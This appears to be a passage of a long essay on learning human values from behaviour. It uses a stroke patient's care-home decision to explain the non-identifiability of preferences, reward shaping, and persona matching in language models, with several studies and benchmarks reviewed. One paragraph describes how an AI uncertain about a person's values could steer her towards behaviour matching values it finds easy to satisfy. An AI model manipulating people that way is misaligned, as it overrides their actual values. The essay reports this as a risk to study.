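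The last step of the argument is that a plausible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias, and thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple rule for identifying one.

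This step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If a person's behaviour really comes from values and biases, a plausible explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest program that produces that behaviour. The argument may also prove too much, because the history of the universe could be split into laws and starting conditions in equally absurd ways, for example with a law that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that physicists are wrong to prefer simple theories. The comparison is imperfect because physicists mainly want to predict what will happen, and simplicity may work well for that. Anyone who wants to correct a person's mistakes also needs the right split between values and biases.

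Even without the conjecture, a rule that prefers the simpler explanation of the patient's choices fails. Attachment is simpler because it doesn't involve fear, so the rule would select it whether or not she was afraid. It would treat every bias as a value unless evidence other than her choices showed otherwise.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, and found that absurd explanations still counted as simple. Machine-learning systems use different penalties, such as the one that stops persona settings from becoming extreme. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, points out that the proof doesn't clearly extend to these penalties, although he thinks they would probably fail too.

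### Would a few obvious assumptions be enough?

People regularly work out what someone else wants, and often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because no amount of observation could establish them. Almost everyone would say that a person whose offer for a box of chocolates depends on her social security number is making a mistake, but nothing in her behaviour proves it.

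A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that obvious assumptions would rule out most wrong theories of a person's values. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, which seems reason enough to reject any theory on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that particular absurd theories are easy to exclude, but replied that a vast number of others would remain, and that adding enough information to exclude them all would amount to specifying the person's values by hand. The commenter answered that each test excludes a large class of theories, so the proportion of harmful ones should fall quickly.

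The commenter is probably right about the absurd theories, but both explanations of the patient's choices would pass his test, since neither makes her self-destructive or indifferent to what happens to her. Choosing between them requires a much less obvious assumption, and a doctor and a daughter could reasonably disagree about it.

Another reply is to include known biases in the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to do this, adding biases by hand and learning the whole planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested the second with a neural network that learned how a person plans. This could produce better estimates of reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained.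 The paper recommends combining learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

Abels and colleagues took a middle course of this sort with language models playing games about shared resources. Their model has a utility function and five adjustable kinds of imperfection:

- how closely choices follow utilities
- how heavily the player discounts the future
- how often it looks only one step ahead
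- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action
- how often it picks at random

The program estimates all of these together with the preferences. If a player contributes little to a common fund, it may care little about others or may be planning badly, and the program keeps both possibilities open when the data fit both. The combined model predicted new choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning. Good prediction doesn't prove that the program has separated preferences from the other factors correctly, because the two explanations of the patient's choices also predict equally well.

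If the bias is known, it can even make a person's preferences easier to learn. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person would keep away from the hole whichever reward she preferred, so her behaviour would reveal nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better. An observer who knows she is an optimist learns which reward that is, while one who thinks she is rational would misunderstand why she took the risk.

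A third reply is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and stays in against an opponent, Bob. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, though her goals are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. That would only work if the parts of the program were labelled accurately, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

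Even a complete description of the mechanism behind a person's choices may not reveal their values. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until someone flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch may override what the machine wants, release it from something that was stopping it, or change what it wants. Someone could know the full program and still not know which of these is right. The patient's mind is far more complicated than this machine, and evidence about how she thinks could make some explanations of her choices much more likely than others. But that inference would require assumptions about how thoughts relate to values.

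### What a record of behaviour leaves open

A different ambiguity arises when an AI learns from what someone did over time, as in inverse reinforcement learning. It remains even if everyone agrees on how the person makes mistakes.

Part of it comes from the timing of rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can change a reward function in the following way without changing which behaviour is best:

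R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

Here s is the person's situation, a is her action, and s' is the situation that follows. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The potential function Φ can assign any number to each situation, except that the end of life gets zero.

Suppose Φ is 3 in the care home and 0 in every other state, and there is no discounting. Moving into the care home then adds 3 to the patient's reward, and leaving, either by going home or by dying, subtracts 3. The two cancel out for any life that starts outside the care home. A patient who felt great relief on arrival and equal distress on leaving would therefore behave the same as one who felt neither.

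This technique is called reward shaping, and developers use it to guide a learning system with extra rewards without changing the goal. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the environment. The ambiguity it creates is therefore mostly harmless when the AI applies what it has learned to a new situation. The ambiguity could still mislead an AI that planned only a few years ahead, because the AI might count the relief of arriving in care but not the distress of leaving.

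A more dangerous ambiguity comes from uncertain outcomes. Suppose that after each earlier hospital stay, the patient had a 20% risk of a serious fall if she went home, and give recovery in a care home a reward of 0. Perhaps a safe return was worth 1 to her and a fall was worth -3. Or perhaps a safe return was worth only 0.25, and she hardly minded falling, so that a fall was worth 0. The average reward of going home is the same in both cases:

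dreads a fall: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (-3) = 0.2

hardly minds a fall: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2

Both predict the same behaviour while the risk stays at 20%. If the stroke raises it to 50%, the averages become -1 for a woman who dreads falling and 0.125 for one who hardly minds it. The care home would then be better for the first woman, and living at home would be better for the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved a very general version of this. If the probabilities of what follows each action change, the reward function learned from the old behaviour can imply any average reward for the affected actions. This ambiguity arises only if rewards can vary with the outcome of an action, rather than depending only on the situation and the action. But for a risk such as falling, the outcome is what the patient cares about.

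Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, cannot reveal about a person's values. In every row of the table below except the last, they assume that the person's errors follow the logistic formula with a known b.

| Data about the person | What remains open | Effect in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of any two possible stretches of life | Only the rewards of impossible events | None, unless such events become possible |
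| Comparisons of whole lives from the usual starting points | Some reward shaping, and the rewards of events that were out of reach | Harmful if those events come within reach |
| Ordinary behaviour, with errors | Any reward shaping, how reward divides between an action's outcomes, and events out of reach | Harmful if the probabilities of outcomes change |
| Perfect behaviour, without errors | Anything that leaves the same actions best in the situations the person encountered | Harmful if the options or probabilities change |

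An interviewer could find out how much the patient dreads falling by asking her to compare a safe return with a fall, a choice she never faced. She also never had to live at home without being able to speak, so her past behaviour doesn't directly show how much she would mind that. The result about comparisons assumes that her answers contain no systematic bias, so it may not solve the problem of attachment and fear.

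### When the model leaves out something that matters

A model can also confuse two values because it has no separate place for them. If the patient always pictured life at home with her neighbours dropping in, her answers revealed only the value of the house and the neighbours together:

value of the house + value of the neighbours = 1

Suppose that a year in care is worth 0.25, and that the neighbours stop coming after the stroke. All her old answers are consistent with the house accounting for either 0.9 or 0.3 of the value of a year at home with visitors. If it accounts for 0.9, two years at home without visitors are worth 1.8, more than the 1.25 for five years in care. If it accounts for only 0.3, they are worth 0.6, and the care home is much better.

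The error is harder to predict if the neighbours appeared in some of the imagined futures and not in others. The fitted value of home would then be roughly

value of the house + value of the neighbours × share of futures that included them

Her answers would also seem inconsistent, because she would sometimes choose home and sometimes choose care when the recorded years were the same. The program would treat this as error and lower its estimate of b, even though each answer made sense to her.

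Abels and colleagues warn of a similar effect when a model leaves out one of the ways people choose imperfectly. For example, if a person tends to repeat her last choice and the model doesn't allow for habit, the program may attribute the repetition to a preference. In persona matching, a language model might guess that neighbours matter to her, but if neighbours were present in every past choice, fitting the persona to those choices cannot show how much they mattered.

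The model may also leave out incommensurable values, which cannot be measured on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating behaviour as approximate utility maximisation partly because people hold such values. If the patient chose home half the time, the logistic formula would imply that the two options were equally good. She may instead have been unable to weigh independence against years of life.

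An interviewer could test this by making one option slightly better. If two years at home and five in care were exactly equal for her and she chose precisely, adding a month at home should lead her to choose home. If she remained just as torn, equality would be a poor explanation. With a low b, however, the extra month would barely change her answers whether or not the original options were equal, so the interviewer would have to offer a larger improvement or ask many times.

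### What can make values identifiable

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that it will never be realistic to eliminate these problems completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. But that may not be necessary, because *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that, under certain conditions, small errors in a model of human behaviour lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. In the patient's case, if fear inflated her years at home by 10%, q would be 0.275 instead of 0.25, and home would still be the better choice. The practical aim is to rule out the explanations that would change the decision.

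Varied situations help most when they change one of the things that always came together in past choices. An interviewer could separate the house from the neighbours by asking about living at home without visitors. The interviewer could separate attachment from fear by questioning the patient during a short stay in the care home, after she had already made the move. Suppose that the fear then disappeared and b stayed the same. If offered three years at home or eight in care, she would choose home 73% of the time if her earlier answers had come from attachment, but only 38% if they had come from fear. About a dozen independent answers to questions this informative would, on average, raise even odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the correct explanation.

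Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios for each game, varying the stakes, the number of rounds and the other player's strategy so that different preferences would favour different actions. They also repeated 100 of the scenarios ten times for each model and persona to measure how much choices varied under identical conditions. Few patients could answer close to that many questions, and they would remember their earlier answers if a question was repeated.

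Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity when each resolves some ambiguity that the other does not. They add that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so data from a new environment may help more than a new questionnaire.

Sometimes an observer has to put a person in a new situation to learn what they value. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people who learn sensibly from experiences that a bias has distorted. Someone who expects care homes to be grim may notice only what is grim about them, and then behave just like someone who visited a worse home with an open mind. The paper proves that, under a fixed bias, an observer can never distinguish two such people by their actions alone. For confirmation bias, which depends on what a person already believes, it also proves that the observer can tell them apart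 after a series of interventions in which the person receives no reward. The proof is about a simplified learner, so it doesn't show that the method would work in a care home.

Interventions also let an AI change the behaviour it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertising, where a system persuades people to buy a product and then concludes that they like it. They show that an AI uncertain about a person's values could even expect to do better by pushing her towards behaviour that fits values that are easy for it to satisfy. A short stay in the care home would be a fair test only if nobody used it to persuade the patient to move.

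Measuring the bias separately can replace some of this variety. The patient could predict how bad each of two week-long stays in care would be, then rate how bad it was while she was there. If her predictions were consistently too pessimistic, that would be evidence that fear distorted her choices. Estimating k from the ratings would take further assumptions, but the estimate would only have to show whether k was above 1.6. Her ratings might also improve because living there had changed what she valued.

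Stated reasons are easier to collect. If the patient had said, "I know I'd be all right there, but I can't face the move," fear would become a much more likely explanation, and attachment would if she had talked about running her own household. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to speech as well, since talking is part of her behaviour and a strange enough planner could produce any words from any values. But her words become informative once we make the ordinary assumption that she was sincere and knew her own mind reasonably well. This assumption can be wrong, as when someone gives a respectable reason for a choice made out of fear.

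Finally, the people using the estimate have to agree on how errors work. If errors follow the logistic formula, they show how much more a person values one option than another, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. A patient who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of her options. A doctor who knew that she ranked a safe return home above the care home, and the care home above a fall, would not know whether she would accept a 50% risk of falling. But Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information from errors depends heavily on their exact form and on having unlimited answers to each question.

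The way a person is asked can also change the form of the errors. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats choosing between options and stating what an option is worth as two imperfect measures of the same preference. It calls equal noise in the two measures a very strong assumption, and finds that if preferences are stable, choices must be noisier than stated valuations. If the patient's choices and her stated valuations disagreed, she might still have had one stable preference that the two methods measured with different errors.

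No measurement can establish whether her fear should count as an error. She might have regarded it as something to overcome, or felt that avoiding a frightening move was worth giving up years of life. In the second case, the doubled years at home would reflect what she cared about, and correcting them would replace her values with someone else's. The hospital has to make an assumption about this before it can use the estimate, and the best evidence would be what she said about her fear while she still could.

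## When a matched persona copies the choices but not the values

As in preference elicitation, different values can produce the same choices in persona matching, where the problem is harder to notice. A utility function with no attribute for surgery can't predict whether someone would want an operation, but a language model playing that person will generate an answer even if none of the person's past choices bear on the question.

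### Three personas that fit the same record

Suppose a developer uses two dials, independence and caution, to match a persona to the stroke patient, and has only three of her past treatment decisions to work from. She chose tablets at home over surgery followed by weeks of nursing, exercises by herself over injections at a clinic, and checking her own blood pressure over going into hospital for tests. Each time, the option that kept her independent was also the safer one.

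Score each decision by how much better the chosen option was for independence and for safety, and suppose that the scores are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). If the dials are set to w1 and w2, the model makes her choice with probability

P(her choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w1 × independence score + w2 × safety score)))

After the stroke, surgeons offer an operation that would probably let her manage without daily help but could kill her. The operation's score is (2, -2).

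| Setting (independence, caution) | Decision (1, 1) | Decision (2, 2) | Decision (3, 3) | Accepts the operation (2, -2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

All three settings have the same misfit, 0.49, and would still be tied after a hundred more decisions of this kind. Testing them on held-out choices from the same record wouldn't distinguish them, because independence and safety go together there as well.

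The fitting procedure must return one setting, so something other than her choices breaks the tie. A penalty on the squared settings selects (0.5, 0.5), because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². If the penalty instead measures distance from the model's usual persona, and that persona is cautious, the procedure selects (0, 1). The hospital would then see only a 12% chance that she wants the operation, and that confident estimate would come entirely from the model's usual persona.

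### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models infer when a value and a superficial feature always occur together. In the paper's example, someone keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. An AI assistant that had learned the value would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that had learned the specialty instead would recommend only family doctors.

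The benchmark uses eleven values. Six are moral duties, such as avoiding harm and correcting past errors, and five are social values, such as tradition and security. The researchers paired them with 20 superficial preferences, such as formal or informal address. In the examples, an invented user might always choose an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test question then swaps the styles, so the user must choose between a tool that avoids harm but writes informally and one that promotes justice and writes formally. The score is the share of test questions on which the model predicts that the user will follow the value rather than the superficial preference.

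Across nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the average score was 0.30, so the models predicted that the user would follow the style about 70% of the time. The scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, all below the 0.50 that guessing would produce. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Forty examples helped no more than five, as might be expected, since every example had the same pairing. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33.

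The researchers checked their materials with people in three ways. Raters distinguished the values from the superficial preferences, with 90% accuracy for the 20 preferences the benchmark uses. When participants learned which value a user held, they predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. In another 210 trials, they identified with 98% accuracy which combination of value and style each option expressed.

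None of these checks had people infer the value from examples, as the models did, so we don't know what a person would score, and 0.50 may be the wrong standard. The examples support both readings equally well, so predicting that the user will follow the style isn't a logical error. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores. They also chose the worst case on purpose by pairing values and styles perfectly, which seldom happens in real life.

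The benchmark shows which way these models lean when the evidence is balanced, and persona matching depends on that. If the patient had always chosen doctors who let her decide, and those doctors were also brisk and formal, a model might match her to brisk, formal doctors. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, as they had told the human participants. A written value profile may therefore help more than adding examples to a list of choices, as long as the profile names the right value.

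The newest model in the test was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and there seem to be no published results for later models. The models saw the examples only in their prompts, and training a model on a person's choices could produce a different result.

### Stereotypes and default values

When a person has said little, a model can still guess their values from who they seem to be. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a 2025 paper on how ChatGPT responds to users' apparent politics, reviews research in which language models inferred users' backgrounds from hints in their prompts and relied on stereotypes about race, gender, age and income. Given only that the patient is an elderly widow who goes to church, a model may assume that she dreads being a burden and would leave the decision to her doctors.

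Guesses like these can pass for knowledge of the individual, because stereotypes are sometimes right. *APM* (2026) describes a test that prevents this by assigning style preferences to users at random. A user's attributes then don't predict what the user likes, so a model can succeed only by learning from the conversation. The test also guards against models that get high ratings from a judge by giving everyone the same long, polite and cautious answers.

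Real conversations leave many values unmentioned. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's positions on 19 values from casual chats. Its ratings correlated at about 0.58 with the people's own answers to a values survey. On a six-point scale, 30% of the ratings matched exactly and 64% were within one point. The model was at a disadvantage on values that never came up in the chats, where it has to rely on something other than what the person said.

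### Choosing between life stories

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model captures the typical person's preferences. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life the reader would prefer. Each story described a whole life in a few paragraphs, including work, family, friendships, income, and the age and cause of death. The researchers varied some details at random, such as income and age at death. They queried the model before publishing the human results, so it could not have learned the answers from their paper.

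The table compares ways of predicting one person's choice. The figures for GPT-5.4 follow from its correlation with people's choices, and the last two rows follow from the researchers' estimates of how often people answer at random and how much their preferences differ.

| Basis for the prediction | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice between the same stories | 61% |
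| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks earlier | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of what most people prefer | 71% |
| Perfect knowledge of what this person prefers | 85% |

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as anyone could by knowing only the majority's preference. The researchers estimate that it identified that preference in 86% of the pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first, although both estimates are imprecise. Going from 71% to 85% would require knowing about the individual. On average, 20% of people really preferred the life that most others rejected, and a model that always follows the majority is wrong about all of them.

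The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as longevity, money, hardship and risk. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results. One explanation they offer is that much of the text a model learns from contains little information about its writer, so the model may never learn how people's characteristics relate to their preferences. Eight answers also provide far less information than the two-hour interviews that helped Park and colleagues' simulations. Abdel Haq and colleagues say their study cannot establish whether a model can reveal a particular individual's preferences.

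The study also found that GPT-5.4 predicted more choices correctly when it reasoned first, even though the trade-offs behind its own choices were then further from people's. When it answered directly, it gave longevity about 45% more weight relative to income than people did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it gave longevity more than twice as much weight as people did, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who looked only at the share of correct predictions would have picked the version with the less accurate trade-off. If a persona of the stroke patient started from a default like this one, it might favour five years in care because of the weight the model gives longevity, regardless of how much weight she gave it.

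### The case for starting from the typical person

A strong starting assumption, or prior, is still very useful. With no information about the patient, a model that followed the majority would be right about 80% of the time if she were as likely to share the majority's view as the people in the life-stories study. A model with no prior would have to guess, and would be right about half the time.

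A few informative answers can also outweigh the prior. Suppose that 80% of patients like her would refuse the risky operation, so the odds are 4 to 1 that she would too. Suppose also that each answer she gives is twice as likely to come from someone who would accept. Each answer halves the odds of refusal, so after three the odds are 2 to 1 that she would accept. A patient who shares the majority's view gets the right recommendation without answering any questions, while an unusual one has to give three informative answers. But her three decisions about treatment would leave the odds at 4 to 1, because either independence or safety could explain them equally well.

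A language model also takes account of features that nobody listed as attributes. In the life-stories study, the 28 basic stories differed in relationships, hobbies, community life and cause of death, and the researchers estimated how much each story was worth in income, apart from the details they had varied. GPT-5.4's valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in people's valuations when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned first. Fitting a bare utility function to capture as much would take a great many answers.

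Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest using a model's choices as the prior, or starting probabilities, for a Bayesian estimate that the person's own answers would correct. People could then inspect the prior and measure how much each answer changed the estimate. In ordinary persona matching, the model's output mixes the prior with the person's answers.

Correcting the prior too readily also causes errors. Xu and colleagues found that personalisation made predictions worse for people who held the majority view. How strong the prior should be depends partly on which patients the hospital most wants to avoid failing. A strong prior leads to fewer mistakes overall but concentrates them on patients with unusual values, who also have the most to gain from an individual estimate.

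### A preference signal that personas share

If a persona's choices came only from imitating how a character talks, we would have little reason to expect a good match on old questions to carry over to new ones. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a more organised basis for choices inside two models. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the utility from the model's activations. On tasks kept back from training, the probe's estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

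The researchers trained this probe on the default Assistant and applied it to Gemma while the model played other characters, including a slacker, a mathematician and a sadist. The sadist's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (-0.15), so a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have done badly. Instead, its estimates correlated with the sadist's preferences at 0.24. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other also changed what the characters chose. On average, the chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 5% to about 95% across the range of strengths tested.

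These results suggest that Gemma's characters partly share an internal signal for how good an option is, but apply it to different things. This makes it more plausible that a matched persona evaluates a new option instead of just copying a manner of speaking. Small details can also affect the signal. When the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to give the character a new interest, the signal rose most for the task matching that interest, out of 50 tasks, in 36 of 40 comparisons.

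The signal shows how much a persona favours an option, but it doesn't show why. A persona that prized independence and one that prized safety would both give a high value to taking tablets at home. A developer who found the signal in a matched persona would know that the persona had preferences, but not whether they were the patient's.

The sharing is also incomplete. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one character and applied it to another, its estimates correlated on average at 0.43 with the second character's preferences but at 0.67 with those of the character it was trained on. A developer who used such a probe to check a persona's values would partly be measuring the values of the character the probe was trained on.

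It is unclear whether probes still transfer when a developer trains a character into the model's weights. They transferred to eleven characters trained into a small Llama model, but barely transferred in either direction between Qwen's Assistant and a sadistic character that the researchers had trained into Qwen. The researchers suggest that larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate. All of these preferences were about which task to do next, which is a very different decision from where to spend the end of one's life.

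### From instructed values to decisions

Even a persona with the right values in its description may not act on them. Abels and colleagues tested this by giving three language models 24 written profiles. Each profile specified how much the model should care about its own earnings, another player's earnings, the environment, and inequality between the players. The models then played three games about shared resources, and the researchers estimated each persona's values from its choices.

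The personas' choices reflected the broad priorities in their instructions. The correlation between instructed and estimated values ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across games. Personas told to care only about their own earnings behaved very differently from those told to care only about the other player's.

Finer differences between profiles often disappeared in the estimates. When profiles gave material outcomes (both players' earnings) a weight of one third, the average estimate was 0.47, and when they gave them a weight of one half, it was 0.48. Personas told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The lower estimate may partly be another case of two values favoring the same choice, because using the shared resource sparingly in that game could both protect the environment and raise the player's own earnings.

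The models' answers to standard questions about preferences did not reliably predict how they played either. Without any profile, all three models answered one-off questions as if the other player's earnings mattered about as much as their own, but in the games they gave the other player's earnings almost no weight. The gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot fully explain it. A persona the developer had matched to the patient's survey answers could therefore still make decisions that those answers would not support.

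Abels and colleagues used one wording of each profile, in short games against scripted opponents, so other instructions might work better. They also invented the profiles and knew the correct weights in advance. With a real patient, the developer would have to estimate the weights first, and any error in the estimate would add to the model's error in acting on it.

### People whom no persona fits

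A person can also lie outside the range of characters a developer can produce with the available settings. Suppose the patient used to climb mountains and likes danger as much as independence. Her true setting on the two dials is (1, -1), but the caution dial does not go below zero.

In the decisions where independence and safety went together, her two preferences would cancel out and she would choose each option half the time. Setting the dials to (0, 0), which represents someone who cares about neither, reproduces this perfectly. That persona accepts the risky operation with a probability of 0.50, but the patient would accept it with a probability of 0.98, since 1 × 2 + (-1) × (-2) = 4. Nothing in the perfect fit shows that her values are outside the dials' range, so she just looks indifferent.

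Real models have similar limits. Feng and colleagues could barely move their "self-interested" dial. But this may be a limit of their method rather than of the model, since a written prompt was enough to make Gemma play a sadist who preferred harmful tasks. Vivid characters may be easier to produce because fiction is full of them and a few words identify them. The weights in Abels and colleagues' games suggest that it is harder to produce someone who cares only a little more about independence than safety, and many patients are probably like that.

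Training a model on the person's own records could work for people whom no prompt or dial can reproduce, but it might also weaken whatever made the personas generalise well. Gilg and colleagues' trained sadist persona no longer shared a detectable preference signal with the Assistant, so a developer could not assume that findings about ordinary personas still applied to it.

### Choices that no human has faced

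If a persona comes mostly from human writing, as Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think, it is reliable where people have written about similar choices. People disagree about how far to trust it beyond that. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* describes personas as an especially tractable way to influence how an AI behaves in situations unlike its training. If a model consistently plays one character, a developer may be able to predict its behavior from that character.

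*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that relying on a persona will fail in the most important case, an AI far more intelligent than any human. A language model's training data contain no real examples of such an AI, so a model that became one would have to extrapolate how its character would behave. The concern is that this extrapolation is a different process from human reflection and need not arrive at the same values. One reply is that people who greatly increased their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either. The problem would then apply to people too, but a persona's extrapolation would be no more reliable.

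The same difficulty arises on a small scale whenever technology creates a new option. Suppose the hospital could send the patient home with a robot that did everything a live-in nurse does. Few people have lived that way, so a model would have to rely largely on fiction and speculation. Even if the developer knew that her true setting was (1, 0), somebody would still have to choose the robot's score on independence. The score might be 2 if she would have seen the robot as freedom from other people's help, giving a 0.88 probability that she would accept it, or -2 if she would have seen it as a machine watching her all day, giving a probability of 0.12. She may never have thought about it, in which case a persona couldn't learn the answer by copying her past choices.

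## Whether people's values are stable enough to learn

Preference elicitation and persona matching both learn from a person's earlier answers, so they work only if she would have given much the same answers on another day. Suppose an interviewer asked the stroke patient on Monday whether she would prefer three years at home or six in care, and she chose home. On Friday the interviewer asked again, and she chose care. How the interviewer should treat the two answers depends on why they differ.

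### Four reasons why an answer changes

She may have been inattentive on one of the days, in which case one answer is a slip and her utility function hasn't changed. The interviewer should give both answers less weight and ask again, because such slips tend to cancel out.

She may also have changed her answer because the question was a close call. If q, the value of a year in care relative to a year at home, is 0.5, the two options are equally good and she will choose each half the time. Her change of answer is then evidence about q. If q is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and b is 1, one answer each way raises the probability that q is 0.5 from 33% to 46%. The real decision can still be clear even if the question was close, since at a q of 0.5, five years in care are clearly better than two at home.

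A third possibility is that she had no preference about this trade-off until the question made her form one. Her answer then depends on the wording or on what she happened to be thinking about. Asking again in the same words could make the estimate more precise without making it more accurate. The interviewer should ask in several ways and treat the spread of answers as uncertainty.

Finally, her values may really have changed. If so, both answers were right when she gave them, but the first is now out of date, and averaging them would produce values she never held.

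Ordinary preference elicitation can account for only the first two reasons, because it treats every change as random error around a fixed utility function. Persona matching makes the same assumption when it adds up the misfit over all of a person's recorded choices. If a person answers the same question once each way, the best-fitting persona is one that has an even chance of giving either answer, whatever the reason for the change.

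### The same questions over ten sessions

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people change their answers to a hard medical question. Participants judged 60 pairs of fictional patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, deciding which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make these pairs harder to recognise. They designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide people.

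The first study recruited 30 people and described the patients by the decades of life they would gain, their children, their drinking and their past crimes. The second recruited 82 and used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. It also showed each repeated pair twice per session. Many participants dropped out, so the results cover only those who gave at least half of the answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

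On the easy pairs, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. In one of the hard pairs in the second study, one patient would gain 25 years of life and had two dependents, while the other would gain 20 years and had one dependent but had waited longer and would be able to work more. People made their usual choice on this pair 86% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers on controversial pairs around 10 to 18% of the time, although the average rates for the four pairs that actually divided people were 10 to 14%.

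These percentages count how often a person gave her own more frequent answer, so someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would still score about 59% on average. They also understate how often two answers from the same person would disagree. Given how much people varied, two separate answers to the hard pair above would differ roughly a fifth of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

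Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People in the second study were asked to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of trials. On the hard pairs, people also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The longer times fit hesitation better than haste, though distraction can also slow people down.

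Close calls explain more of the instability. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers to estimate how much higher that person ranked one patient than the other. On the hard pairs, larger gaps went with more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). The test is slightly circular because the gap was estimated partly from the same answers that were used to measure stability. Boerstler and colleagues add that who gets the kidney still matters to the patients, even if the participant is indifferent between them. A close call is less worrying for the stroke patient because she is deciding for herself and would lose little either way.

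The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session's answers and used it to predict the participant's choice for every possible pair of patients. The table shows how often two such models agreed when both were random forests, a standard machine-learning method.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
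| Two sessions of a simulated person with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Models of the same person therefore disagreed on about one pair in five, and agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of different people. This comparison understates how distinctive people are, because the same-person models in the first row were less precise. Each was based on only one session, while each model in the comparison between different people used all of a participant's sessions.

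The gap between the first and last rows could be partly or wholly noise. Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next, but their simulated person never made a mistake. Someone with fixed values who made ordinary random errors would also produce session models that agreed less than 88% of the time.

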